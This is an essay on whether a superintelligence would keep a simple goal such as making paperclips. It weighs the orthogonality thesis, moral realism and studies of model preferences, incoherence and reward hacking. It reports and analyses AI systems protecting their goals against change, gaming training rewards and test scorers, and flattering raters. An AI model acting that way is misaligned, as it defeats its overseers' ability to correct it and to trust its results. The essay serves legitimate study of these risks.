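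Häggström imagines a stronger machine that kidnaps a paperclip maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems. If the maximizer refuses, the kidnapper will destroy it and every paperclip the kidnapper can find. If it obeys, the kidnapper will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The maximizer obeys because that leaves more paperclips. It would also have obeyed if the kidnapper had wanted a world without trees, so the goal it adopts depends on who has power over it. Häggström adds that the outcome depends on how the machine makes decisions, because a machine that followed functional decision theory, a controversial theory meant partly to protect agents from blackmail, would apparently refuse.

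Many traits that would help a machine bargain are unpleasant. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, and one visibly hates to accept less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. A visible taste for revenge can deter attackers in the same way. Miller and colleagues also describe a paperclip maximizer that allies with a thumbtack maximizer by agreeing that both will value the two products equally. They then meet a more powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks are worth it. The former paperclip maximizer thus comes to hate paperclips after two changes to its goal, each of which made sense at the time.

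Miller and colleagues expect that when machines have many evenly matched rivals and a slight disadvantage is fatal, they will give up nearly all of their original goals in favor of whatever best influences the others. This is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence with many equals would stay single-minded. But competition selects for what helps a machine survive, whether or not it is worthwhile.

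Bostrom mentions another exception that favors simple goals. If part of a goal takes a lot of storage and rarely affects a decision, an agent has reason to delete that part. A machine with a long and subtle goal would have more to delete than one that counts paperclips.

### If there is a moral truth to find

Aaronson makes the best-known complaint about the idea that a paperclip maximizer would keep its goal. He says the maximizer would have to understand human moral philosophy better than any human does in order to deceive us, yet would never use that understanding to question its goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is "trivial". *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a LessWrong essay that quotes him, develops the complaint into an argument from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. The essay argues that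 moral realism is probably correct, and that a superintelligence would therefore discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would pursue pleasure.

The essay's author puts the probability of moral realism at about 85 percent and the orthogonality thesis at about 50 percent. If only realism threatens the thesis, these figures imply that, given realism, there is about a 59 percent chance (0.5 divided by 0.85) that a superintelligence would both find the moral truth and act on it. Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combined claim that realism is true and that a superintelligence would find the moral truth and act on it. He doubts this claim, but he agrees that it would defeat most of his reasoning about why the machine would keep its goal.

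The case for realism is respectable. Torturing infants for fun seems wrong, and it seems it would still be wrong if everyone approved. The author also notes that most philosophers are realists. But the 85 percent figure is one person's estimate, and a commenter reports having had the opposite intuition since childhood. The author then raises the figure to 92.5 percent by arguing that, if realism is false, there is an even chance that nothing matters, in which case human extinction wouldn't be bad. That argument might affect how much we should worry, but it can't make a machine more likely to stop pursuing paperclips.

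The author argues that we should expect a superintelligence to find the moral truth, if there is one. Moral truths, on this view, are like the truths of mathematics or the fact that no bachelor is married, which a machine able to take over the world would surely know. Evolution shaped us to have children, and we still became able to work out which preferences are irrational. The author also thinks that imagining a brilliant machine with no grasp of morality is like imagining a brilliant person who denies evolution. We can do it, but we should still expect a good general reasoner to get evolution right.

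But a machine that got evolution wrong would make bad predictions about bacteria and fossils, and would have a reason to correct itself. It is hard to see what prediction would fail if it got morality wrong. To handle people, it needs to know what they think is right, and it could know that whether or not they are correct. The comparison with mathematics is also less reassuring than it seems. As another commenter points out, Euclid's assumption about parallel lines seemed self-evident until mathematicians found other geometries that are just as consistent without it. There might likewise be several consistent moralities, and reasoning alone might not pick out the true one. Still, if moral truths exist and careful thought can reach them, a superintelligence would be better placed to find them than we are, though it might not do so soon. Someone in the discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper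 jokes that a Go machine might destroy all life and spend 30 million years proving theorems about Go before it reflected and saw its mistake.

The weakest step in the argument is from knowing what is right to caring about it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and have no inclination to avoid it. Internalists say this is impossible. If a friend told you that lying was wrong but that this didn't make her even slightly reluctant to lie, you would wonder whether she meant it. Externalists say that moral beliefs move most of us only because we already want to do what is right. They often cite psychopaths, some of whom can tell you which acts are wrong but don't care.

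An internalist can reply that psychopaths know only what other people call wrong, as an atheist may know what a church calls a sin. This protects the connection between moral belief and motivation, but it makes moral truth harder for a machine to grasp. If nobody grasps that killing is wrong until the thought makes them somewhat reluctant to kill, a machine could read all of moral philosophy and predict every human moral judgment without grasping it. Bostrom allows that some moral facts may motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, but replies that a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to comprehend them fully.

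His reply about overriding desires works even if the machine does comprehend them. Internalists usually claim only that a moral belief provides some motivation. Häggström compares a paperclip maximizer's dedication to that of a drug addict who robs his old mother to pay for his next dose, and such a man may well know that he is doing wrong. If the wrongness of killing weighed as much with a machine as the loss of a thousand paperclips, it would spare people when that meant losing only a few paperclips, but not when their atoms and their planet could be made into trillions. Such a machine would no longer be single-minded, so someone who cares about the exact definition could count this in the objection's favor, but the outcome for people would be almost the same.

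The essay gives two answers to Bostrom. The first is that engineers can't write an overriding desire directly into a modern AI, because they train these systems and accept the result. This may be true, but Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, not what engineers are likely to build. The second is that anyone who experienced pleasure would realize it was worth more than paperclips, however strongly they had wanted paperclips. This assumes that the machine can feel pleasure. It also assumes that the experience would outweigh the old desire, which the addict's case gives us some reason to doubt.

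Bostrom also suggests that a superintelligence might have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires. The planner with a search, a world model and a scoring rule partly fits this description. Its world model could contain the sentence "making more paperclips is wrong", and the scoring rule would still count paperclips, because nothing connects the two. A critic can say that the planner doesn't truly believe the sentence, but it would still build the factories. To rule out such a planner, the critic would have to show that no machine can plan at a superhuman level unless its moral conclusions affect its choices. The critic could fairly complain that Bostrom assumes such a mind can be highly intelligent, but then neither of them has proved anything about it.

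Parfit's example of a man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays is meant to show that a desire can be irrational. The essay's author thinks that the man would lose this indifference if he were fully rational, and that a superintelligence would similarly lose its interest in paperclips. Yet in Parfit's description the man makes no factual mistake. He knows that the pain will be just as bad, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. If his preference is irrational anyway, that is some support for realism about what we have reason to want. But he already knows every fact we would use to change his mind, so all he has left to learn is that he ought to care. Internalists and externalists disagree about whether learning that would move him.

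The man's preferences also change with the day of the week, so he keeps paying to reverse his own decisions. On Monday he will pay to move Wednesday's operation to Tuesday, even though it will hurt far more then. When the surgeon starts cutting on Tuesday, he will pay to put it off until Wednesday, and on Wednesday he will pay to move it to the following Tuesday. A clever man would notice that he was losing money and might therefore try to get rid of the indifference. A paperclip maximizer wants the same thing every day, so it has no such conflict to resolve.

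Even if the whole argument succeeds, it may not rule out simple goals. The essay's author favors utilitarianism, whose hedonistic form has a simple goal: to produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. Bostrom has discussed how, if that theory were true, a superintelligence could convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. As a compromise, he suggested leaving us the Milky Way. The essay's author accepts that if killing us were objectively good, it ought to happen. So a machine that makes moral discoveries might replace a trivial goal with another simple one and still be unsafe for us.

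### What people use when they reconsider

Müller and Cannon rest much of their case on the fact that humans revise their goals. They say that someone brought up to care about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and change it. This is surely true, but she would do it by comparing the counting with other things she cares about, such as company, respect or being useful. She might get lonely on the beach, notice that her friends pity her, envy her sister, who is a nurse, and realize that nobody will ever use the total. Müller and Cannon themselves observe that we often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another.

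A participant in the discussion of the paper thinks that all ethical reasoning persuades by appealing to something the listener already finds desirable. If I tell you that it is ethical to buy bananas and paint them purple, you will ask why. If I answer that too many bananas are yellow, you will ask why that matters, and I won't persuade you until I reach something you already want. A paperclip maximizer would ask the same questions, but it has no loneliness or envy to appeal to, so the only answer that could satisfy it is that there would be more paperclips.

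This account doesn't cover every case, since people who fall in love or have a child may find that they care about something new. Müller and Cannon cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who writes about experiences, such as becoming a vampire, that change what a person wants in ways the person couldn't have judged beforehand. Perhaps a superintelligence could acquire new goals this way. But parents usually come to love their children because human beings respond to babies that way, not because they reasoned about it. A machine without that response could care for a baby for years without feeling anything for it. Reasoning would also help a machine foresee such a change, and a paperclip maximizer would try to prevent it, just as it refused the pill.

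The objector's better reply is that people often don't know what their final goals are. Bostrom suggests that this may be why we let them drift so easily. Häggström thinks our flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion rather than intelligence, since we try one aim after another until something suits us. A superintelligence might be similarly confused if its makers had never written down its goal. It might then have to work out what it wanted, and in doing so it could come to want something else. A single simple goal would then be less likely to last, but the result would depend on the machine's initial tendencies, which might not be humane.

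Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures a mind that changes its goals as moving through a space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a mind can come to rest almost anywhere in that space. If the moral realist's argument is right, every sufficiently intelligent mind ends up at the same point. The number of resting places may also be somewhere in between. A LessWrong commenter imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent. They might drop many opinions they couldn't defend and still never agree on which country to love, because that preference came from history rather than argument. Making paperclips seems to be a good candidate for a resting place, since the goal doesn't conflict with itself and a machine that has it will protect it.

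The argument that reflection would lead any superintelligence to give up a trivial goal requires that moral realism is true, that intelligence can discover moral truth, and that knowing this truth would motivate any mind strongly enough to override its other goals. Someone who gives realism 85 percent, and gives each of the other two premises a 50 percent chance if the preceding ones hold, should give all three together about 21 percent. That is too high to ignore, and people can examine and debate these premises, which they can't do with a bare feeling of absurdity. A weaker version, in which moral knowledge motivates only minds built somewhat like ours, would still allow for a superintelligence that keeps a trivial goal and would affect only how likely engineers are to build one. In either version, the objector can't be more confident in the conclusion than in its least certain premise.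 For most people that will be the premise about motivation, which philosophers were already debating in Hume's day.

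## Whether training tends to produce a single simple goal

A superintelligence can keep a trivial goal only if it has one to begin with. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be "easier to create an AI with simple goals" than one with human-like values. If that is true of current methods, it supports the likelihood claim, that the superintelligences people build may well have simple goals. But the methods have changed a great deal since 2012, and the objection is strongest against the likelihood claim.

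### From written goals to trained ones

Bostrom's remark makes sense if programmers write the goal themselves, because a goal like counting paperclips is much easier to write. A few lines of code can check the digits of pi, but nobody knows how to write code that checks whether a life is going well. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of a shopper choosing a product. She may care about its price, safety, beauty and sustainability, and about much else if she keeps thinking. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, a programmer would have to put a number on the product's elegance and decide whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. People are also unaware of most of the values they use, so they couldn't list them for the programmer.

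Today's language models get whatever goals they have from training, not from engineers writing them out. Engineers first train a model to predict the next word in billions of documents that people wrote. Then people rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Engineers also reward the model for many other things, such as writing code that passes tests. Which goals, if any, this training tends to produce therefore matters more than how much code a goal would take.

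A model that can continue almost any human text has learned a lot about what people value. Bostrom considered a similar case in 2012, a machine copied from a human brain. He thought it might inherit the person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. A language model isn't a copy of a brain, but it also learns from human writing. Something close to human values may therefore be easier to produce in it than a devotion only to paperclips, which would require an engineer to remove everything else the model had picked up. This reverses Bostrom's comparison, but only if the model adopts some of the values it learns about, and it can learn to predict what a murderer in a crime novel will say without adopting the murderer's values.

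A complicated model could still end up with a simple goal, such as getting a high reward for its own sake. That goal is short to state and concerns one kind of thing. Heylighen retells an example of Yudkowsky's in which engineers ask a superintelligence to make people happy, and it measures happiness by counting smiles and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. The engineers never specified that goal, but it is as simple and trivial as making paperclips.

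However, the reward used to train a system need not become the system's goal. Evolution favored people who left more descendants, yet people use birth control and care about mathematics. Training a model on human ratings leaves the same gap between reward and goal. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that ratings don't clearly distinguish a model being helpful from a model getting people to say it is helpful.

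Suppose that raters prefer the most helpful answer in 980 of 1,000 conversations and a flattering answer in the other 20. A model that tries to help will miss the top rating 20 times, while a model that tries to win approval can get it every time. But a third model might do just as well by imitating a polite expert and flattering anyone who seems upset, without trying to achieve anything beyond the conversation. The ratings depend only on the answers, so they don't favor the second model over the third. Yudkowsky and Soares say that modern AIs are learning to put approval ahead of what is good for people. Winning approval would be a simple goal, but they don't claim that it is any model's only goal.

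Training could produce a simple goal, most plausibly an attachment to the reward or to something that usually goes with it. There are two arguments from 2026 against expecting this in a very intelligent system.

### Intelligence and values that develop together

Heylighen, who works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, starts with the example of an animal that spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter. Following Donald Campbell, who studied knowledge as a product of evolution, he calls mechanisms like this taste "vicarious selectors", because they stand in for natural selection by stopping a harmful behavior before it kills the animal. Over time evolution added many more, including pain, fear, curiosity and attachment. Each responds to its own part of the situation, and they are not combined into a single score.

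These values also direct the animal's attention, which matters because no agent can examine everything that might be relevant, a difficulty known as the frame problem. Heylighen illustrates it with chess. A player has about 30 possible moves on each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. There are also 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. In his view, animals cope because their many values rule out nearly all the options beforehand, and language models do so because they have learned from people which continuations make sense.

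Heylighen argues that a machine that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would have no such help. It would have to consider rust, termites, hurricanes, burrowing rodents and every other possible obstacle, then every remedy for each, and how the remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal would prevent termite damage but introduce rust. He concludes that no amount of computing power would be enough to do this.

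Heylighen's chess example suggests a flaw in this argument, because Stockfish tries only to win and yet doesn't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences. It concentrates on promising moves and judges positions by signs that usually go with winning, such as having more pieces. It depends on these signs much as an animal depends on taste, but it will give up its queen if that leads to checkmate. Heylighen acknowledges that programs use such shortcuts, but he replies that they tend to work only for one kind of problem, and that a general-purpose agent needs values that tell it whether it is moving in the right direction. That may be true, but all of those values could be instrumental. A paperclip maximizer could learn to watch for rust because rust ruins steel. It could also act without first eliminating every conceivable obstacle, as a stationery company does when it opens a factory.

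The argument works better as a description of language models, which learn facts and values from the same sentences. If someone asks such a model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it will suggest machinery and materials, and a very clever one might suggest new molecular techniques. Heylighen says there is zero probability that it will propose human flesh as a raw material. That estimate is too low, especially since engineers keep training these models after they have learned from text. But it is reasonable to think that a model that starts with many human concerns won't usually end up with only one, and this counts against the likelihood claim.

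Heylighen expects that a language model forced to maximize a single quantity would become less flexible, less creative, and more likely to exploit loopholes in the measure. These effects give developers some reason to avoid such training, but they also mean that a model could lose the variety it gets from human text if later training pushed hard enough in one direction. He allows that "some misguided company" might build an AI obsessed with one goal, but thinks it astronomically unlikely that such an AI would become powerful enough to exterminate humanity.

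### Goals that survive competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. It denies that such a simple goal would be likely to last among machines that improve themselves and compete. This argument doesn't depend on the claim that simple-minded machines would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities.

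According to the post, keeping the goal takes work. The machine has to preserve its idea of a paperclip while its picture of the world changes, which is Taylor's problem about concepts. It has to keep valuing paperclips after learning that it does so only because of an accident in training. It also has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. Its rivals may value intelligence and power directly and so avoid this work. The author calls the extra work a tax and thinks it may make the machine lose in a ruthless race.

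Even a small handicap matters if there are enough rounds. If two kinds of machine start out equally common, and in each round the paperclip maximizers multiply by 1 percent less than their rivals, they will make up about 27 percent of the total after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500. But if one machine gains control of the world in the third round, the handicap will have had almost no effect on which kind it is.

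The author accepts that the crux is the possibility that a machine with a stupid goal needs to win only once. The author replies that ruling the world is also hard, since the winner would have to repair itself, control its own descendants and guard against threats it can't fully predict. These demands give the winner good reason to stay intelligent, but not much reason to change its goal. Without rivals, nobody would punish a small inefficiency, and the winner could value intelligence purely as a means of protecting its paperclips.

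Some burdens on the list are less convincing than others. Learning that a desire has an accidental origin doesn't usually remove it. People who know they like sugar because it helped their ancestors survive still like it. The post describes humans as still "embarrassingly mammalian" but cites the Large Hadron Collider and rockets as signs that our old drives have broadened, so that a wish to explore the next valley has become a wish to map the universe. This is some evidence that intelligence broadens goals, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that began with one goal, because humans began with many drives that could combine and conflict.

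A commenter under the post doubts that competition favors intelligence. The commenter argues that ants do extremely well without much of it, and that tiny programs that replicated using very few resources and copied useful tricks from each other might crowd out a few very intelligent ones. The author replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Both may be right, since whether competition favors intelligence depends on what the machines are competing for and how quickly they can copy each other.

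But if selection works as Lumpenspace expects, the winners will value more intelligence for its own sake. Lumpenspace forecasts this too, and "more intelligence" is itself a simple goal. Lumpenspace also expects capable systems to have increasingly abstract motives that vary with context, which sounds less simple, but says that if there is one final destination, it is "intelligence optimization itself". The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that machines will end up wanting paperclips, but it doesn't show that they won't end up with a simple goal. Lumpenspace also doesn't promise that the result would be good for people, and declines to argue that peaceful coexistence is likely.

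Neither argument rules out a superintelligence with a simple goal. The post concedes that one is possible, and Heylighen's case against it depends on ignoring shortcuts that serve a single goal. But both arguments give reasons to think that training or competition wouldn't usually produce one, and researchers can look for signs of this in current models.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

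Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have preferences that fit together or merely repeat opinions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then presented these outcomes in pairs to 23 models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary) and asked which they would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and swapped the order of the outcomes, so that a tendency to answer "A" would not be mistaken for a preference.

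They first checked for cycles, like the earlier one among apples, pears and plums. The three comparisons among three options can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model choosing at random would be expected to produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. The largest models did so in less than 1 percent.

They also tried to describe each model's choices with one scale of value. Each outcome x gets an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

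Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the parrot has an average value of 1, the property rights have an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the parrot about 84 percent of the time. The researchers fitted these values to some of a model's choices and used them to predict others. The predictions became more accurate as models got larger.

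Larger models also treated uncertain outcomes more consistently. The value they placed on a gamble was closer to its expected value, calculated in the same way as for the planner choosing between paperclips and stamps.

These results are evidence about whether models have coherent preferences, which a single-minded agent would need, but they don't show that the preferences are simple. A machine that cared only about paperclips would rank all 500 outcomes consistently, but so would a machine that cared about 500 different things. The rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found look more like the second machine's. They covered policies on health care and immigration, human lives, money and the welfare of AIs. To test whether two narrower concerns might explain the rankings, the researchers compared each ranking with how much power an outcome would give an AI and how far it would help the AI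 spread copies of systems like itself. The correlations were moderate both for spreading copies, where they exceeded 50 percent for some models, and for power that involved no coercion. Larger models generally disliked coercive power. If a model cared about only one of these things, its ranking should have correlated almost perfectly with that thing.

There is also some evidence against single-minded pursuit. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a Boston museum, the largest models named the option they valued most a little over 60 percent of the time. The share rose with model size, which the researchers interpret as models increasingly using their preferences to make decisions. But a model that picks something else more than a third of the time isn't yet maximizing anything very strictly.

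One result fits the earlier argument that agents protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and larger models preferred these futures less when the original preference was strong. The researchers add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. The whole experiment calls for the same caution, because answering "A" has no consequences for a model, and a model trained on human text may answer as a certain sort of character would without acting that way when carrying out a task.

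### Do their mistakes follow a pattern?

A model might appear to have coherent preferences and still be unable to pursue any goal steadily. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models fail in the same way each time. A model that keeps making the same mistake may be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, while one that makes a different mistake each time is more like a faulty machine than a schemer.

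They separated the two by splitting the error into parts. The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and the variance measures how much its answers scatter around their own average. The total error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Their measure of incoherence is the variance divided by the total. Suppose that the right answer to a question is 10 and that each of three models answers it twice:

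| Answers | Bias squared | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 and 15 | 9 | 4 | 4/13, or about 0.31 |

The experiments used versions of this measure suited to multiple-choice questions and code. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. They answered questions about science and general knowledge, fixed software bugs, and took tests about AI safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

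The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more of its error came from inconsistency. Hard questions take longer and could have explained this result, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but much more incoherent. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy.

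Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that a larger model learns the right objective faster than it learns to keep moving toward it over many steps. They expect advanced AI to fail more often by causing something like industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a bad goal.

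This bears directly on whether an AI would be single-minded, but hardly at all on whether its goal would be simple. A model that can't stick to one plan would be as bad at filling the world with paperclips as at curing cancer. But incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If the squared bias falls from 10 to 1 and the variance from 10 to 3, incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent, even though the model's answers vary much less. A model can also make varied mistakes while pursuing a consistent goal. A student who wants only to leave the exam early may guess differently every time, and her answers will look incoherent to a teacher who assumes she is trying to get them right.

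Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Very few of the ways a complicated system could behave involve steadily optimizing one fixed thing, so we shouldn't expect an AI to do so without considerable effort. But companies are making that effort, because customers want agents that can finish long tasks. Some remedies already work. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged, though this doesn't work for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

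The researchers note that the score in their tasks measured roughly what people wanted. They worry that when a reward is badly chosen, more capable models will make fewer random mistakes and pursue the wrong target more consistently. The likelihood claim depends heavily on such cases, which their experiments did not include.

### Models that chase the score

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture, as a student does by memorizing the answers to last year's exam. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models trained on four games, each with a different built-in flaw. The flaws involved obeying rules only in certain contexts, a stand-in measure, tampering with the reward, and a model's evaluation of itself. The models were trained by reinforcement learning, which makes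 rewarded behavior more likely, and they often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

An agent that wanted only a high reward would behave this way, so the finding is at least relevant to simplicity. But a model that had learned a separate trick for each game, and had no overall goal, would behave the same way. One way to tell them apart is to see how the cheating spreads. A model that cheats in new games wherever cheating raises its score might have the simple goal of scoring well. If learning to cheat also made it rude or dishonest where this earned no reward, it would have something more like a bad character, which is not a simple goal. Reward hacking that spread to unrelated behavior would therefore be alarming, but the paperclip maximizer would be a less accurate picture of what had gone wrong.

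In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI, reported that agents in one of OpenAI's tests seemed mainly preoccupied with how the test's scorer worked. A fixation on a scorer is about as narrow and pointless as a fixation on paperclips, so the report makes it harder to claim that no capable system would behave so absurdly. But a wish to do well on the test would explain the same interest, so the report doesn't show that the agents cared about scorers for their own sake.

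*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) is about instrumental goals in models trained by reinforcement learning. Despite the paper's title, evidence of such goals is no guide to how many final goals a model has or how simple they are, because an agent balancing a dozen complicated goals would have instrumental goals too.

The experiments give the objection some support. Researchers have found that models say they care about many things and that they behave quite inconsistently on long tasks. But models will also pursue a narrow measure when training rewards it. All of this evidence comes from systems far short of superintelligence, and engineers may train later ones much harder on fewer measures. For now, a superintelligence built by present methods seems more likely than not to have a mixture of goals.

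### If the paperclips are unlikely

Yudkowsky and Soares would agree. They expect AIs to have strange and complicated goals, and compare today's systems to a squirrel with its many shallow impulses. They think it fairly likely that a superintelligence built by present methods would pass through such a stage and inherit "a variety of messy and mistargeted goals". Another part of the book's online material, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, describes an AI with many motives that have little in common with human ones.

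*Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, which discusses the AI in the book's story, argues that an AI's preferences will be weird and at least slightly different from what anyone intended, and that even small differences will be enough for it to prefer a world without us. This argument doesn't require the AI's goals to be simple. Some invented figures show how little the objection would then reduce the danger. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a superintelligence has a simple, harmful goal, a 30 percent chance that it has complicated, harmful goals, and a 69 percent chance that it is harmless. The total danger is 31 percent. If the objection rules out the simple goal completely and the other two chances stay in the same proportion, the danger falls to 30 divided by 99, or just over 30 percent.

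The argument would lower the estimated danger much more for an objector who thought that simple goals made up most of it. If that objector put the chance of a simple harmful goal at 30 percent and of a complicated one at 1 percent, ruling out the simple ones would reduce the danger from 31 percent to about 1.4 percent. So the objection can be a good answer to someone who fears a literal paperclip maximizer, but it does almost nothing to answer Yudkowsky and Soares.

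A mixture of goals might still be safer than a single one, because it is more likely to include a goal that concerns people. If a superintelligence cared even slightly about our survival, it might leave us the Earth, since the Earth is a very small part of what it could reach. But caring about people in some way isn't the same as wanting what is good for them. Dog breeders, for example, are fond of pugs but have bred them with faces so flat that many can hardly breathe.

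Some critics are more hopeful because of how current models behave. Heylighen says that language models give ethical answers by default and seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. He adds that people can watch a model closely and retrain it if it keeps making the same mistake. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* allows that a model's drives might be alien. It argues that if a tangle of strange drives produces the good behavior we see now, even in situations unlike those in training, a similar tangle may do so in more powerful systems. It also grants that alien motives are harder for people to predict.

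This is a better reason for hope than the feeling that paperclips are silly, because it rests on observable behavior. Its strength depends on where the models behaved well. A model whose only goal was approval would also give kind and sensible answers whenever it expected people to like them, so good behavior in ordinary conversations is nearly as likely if the critics are wrong as if they are right. Good behavior in unfamiliar situations, or where bad behavior would have earned a higher score, is stronger evidence, but the results there are mixed. Models often exploited the flaws in the four games, and Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference it might deny if asked directly. That preference is not a simple goal, and very probably nobody at OpenAI intended it.

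## What evidence would settle the question

One superintelligence that clearly pursued a simple goal would prove the possibility claim. No number of failed attempts to build one would refute it, because the next design might work. Mathematicians failed for two thousand years to find a way to trisect any angle with a compass and straightedge, but the question stayed open until Wantzel proved that no such method exists. To refute the possibility claim, an objector likewise needs an argument that such a mind is incoherent.

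The other two claims are matters of degree, so a single example can't settle either. A paperclip maximizer could exist and still have taken ten times as much computing power to build as a machine with some other goal. It could also be the only paperclip maximizer anyone ever builds. Researchers have to test the claim that a simple goal takes no extra resources by comparing systems that differ in their goals and in as little else as possible. To test the claim about likelihood, they have to find out how often ordinary methods of building AI produce a simple goal.

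Both sides should write down their predictions before anyone runs an experiment, because otherwise either could explain away almost any result.

| Claim | Its defender predicts | The objector predicts | What would change the defender's mind | What would change the objector's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | At least one design can reach superintelligence and keep a simple goal | Every design loses the goal or stops improving first | A proof that the combination is contradictory | One clear case |
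| No extra cost | Systems with humane and odd goals are about equally able at every scale | Systems with odd goals fall further behind as they grow | A gap that widens with scale under several training methods | A gap that stays small or shrinks |
| Likelihood | Ordinary training often produces one narrow goal | Ordinary training nearly always produces many goals | Reliable inspections that keep finding many goals in the most capable systems | Reliable inspections that find one narrow goal in several of them |

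Heylighen gives a reason for the objector's prediction that a simple goal would make a machine less capable. He argues that evolved intelligence is shaped by values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. In his view, classical decision theory simply assumes that knowledge and values are separate. If his argument also applies to machines, a machine that needs only paperclips should learn less about the world than one with many needs, and tests of general ability should show the difference.

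### The cost of an odd goal

Researchers could test this by building a simulated town with farms, factories and hospitals, and training AI systems to run it. Some systems would earn reward for each year of healthy life among the residents, and others for each paperclip in the town's warehouses. The simulation would count both, so neither goal would be harder to compute. Each pair, with one system per goal, would start from the same untrained network and get the same computing power. Since two systems can differ by chance, the researchers should train perhaps ten pairs at each of three network sizes.

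A test of systems that value only paperclips should also include a group that values a weighted mixture of ten trivial objects, and another that values a mixture of health, education, friendship and safety. These groups would help because objectors disagree about what is wrong with paperclips. Lumpenspace thinks they are boring, while Heylighen objects to having only one thing to value. If the paperclip systems fell behind but the systems with ten trivial goals kept up, the problem would be having a single goal rather than a silly one.

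The researchers would then test every system on unfamiliar problems in mathematics and engineering, and on predicting what people will do. A system that cares only about paperclips has no reason to try hard on a test, so the researchers would have to reward it, as the alien in Yudkowsky's argument rewards people. The reward for each correct answer would be something that system values, such as more paperclips in the warehouse or more years of healthy life for people.

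Here are two possible results, with invented scores out of 100:

| Size of system | Humane goal | Odd goal, result A | Gap | Odd goal, result B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 38 | 2 | 38 | 2 |
| Medium | 60 | 58 | 2 | 54 | 6 |
| Large | 80 | 78 | 2 | 65 | 15 |

Result A favors the claim that an odd goal adds no extra difficulty. The gap stays at 2 points while the scores double, so the odd-goal systems rise from 95 percent of their partners' score to 97.5 percent. Result B favors the objector, because the odd-goal systems fall from 95 percent of their partners' score to 81 percent as size increases. The small systems score the same in both cases, so testing only small systems could not distinguish the two results.

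A defender could still blame result B on the training. Perhaps a system rewarded only for paperclips doesn't learn psychology, but could use it well if it did. The researchers could check by training other systems for general ability first and giving them their goals afterwards. If the gap disappeared, the odd goal would make knowledge harder to acquire but not harder to use. That would still be a drawback, but engineers could avoid it by training systems in that order.

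Some experiments come partway to this design. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues trained three small language models to take on various characters, including one that loves all living beings and one that hides malice in advice that sounds helpful. They then gave the models five standard tests. The malicious version's average score was lower than the loving version's by about 5 points for Gemma 3 4B, 5 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters, so an objector might think the gap grows with size.

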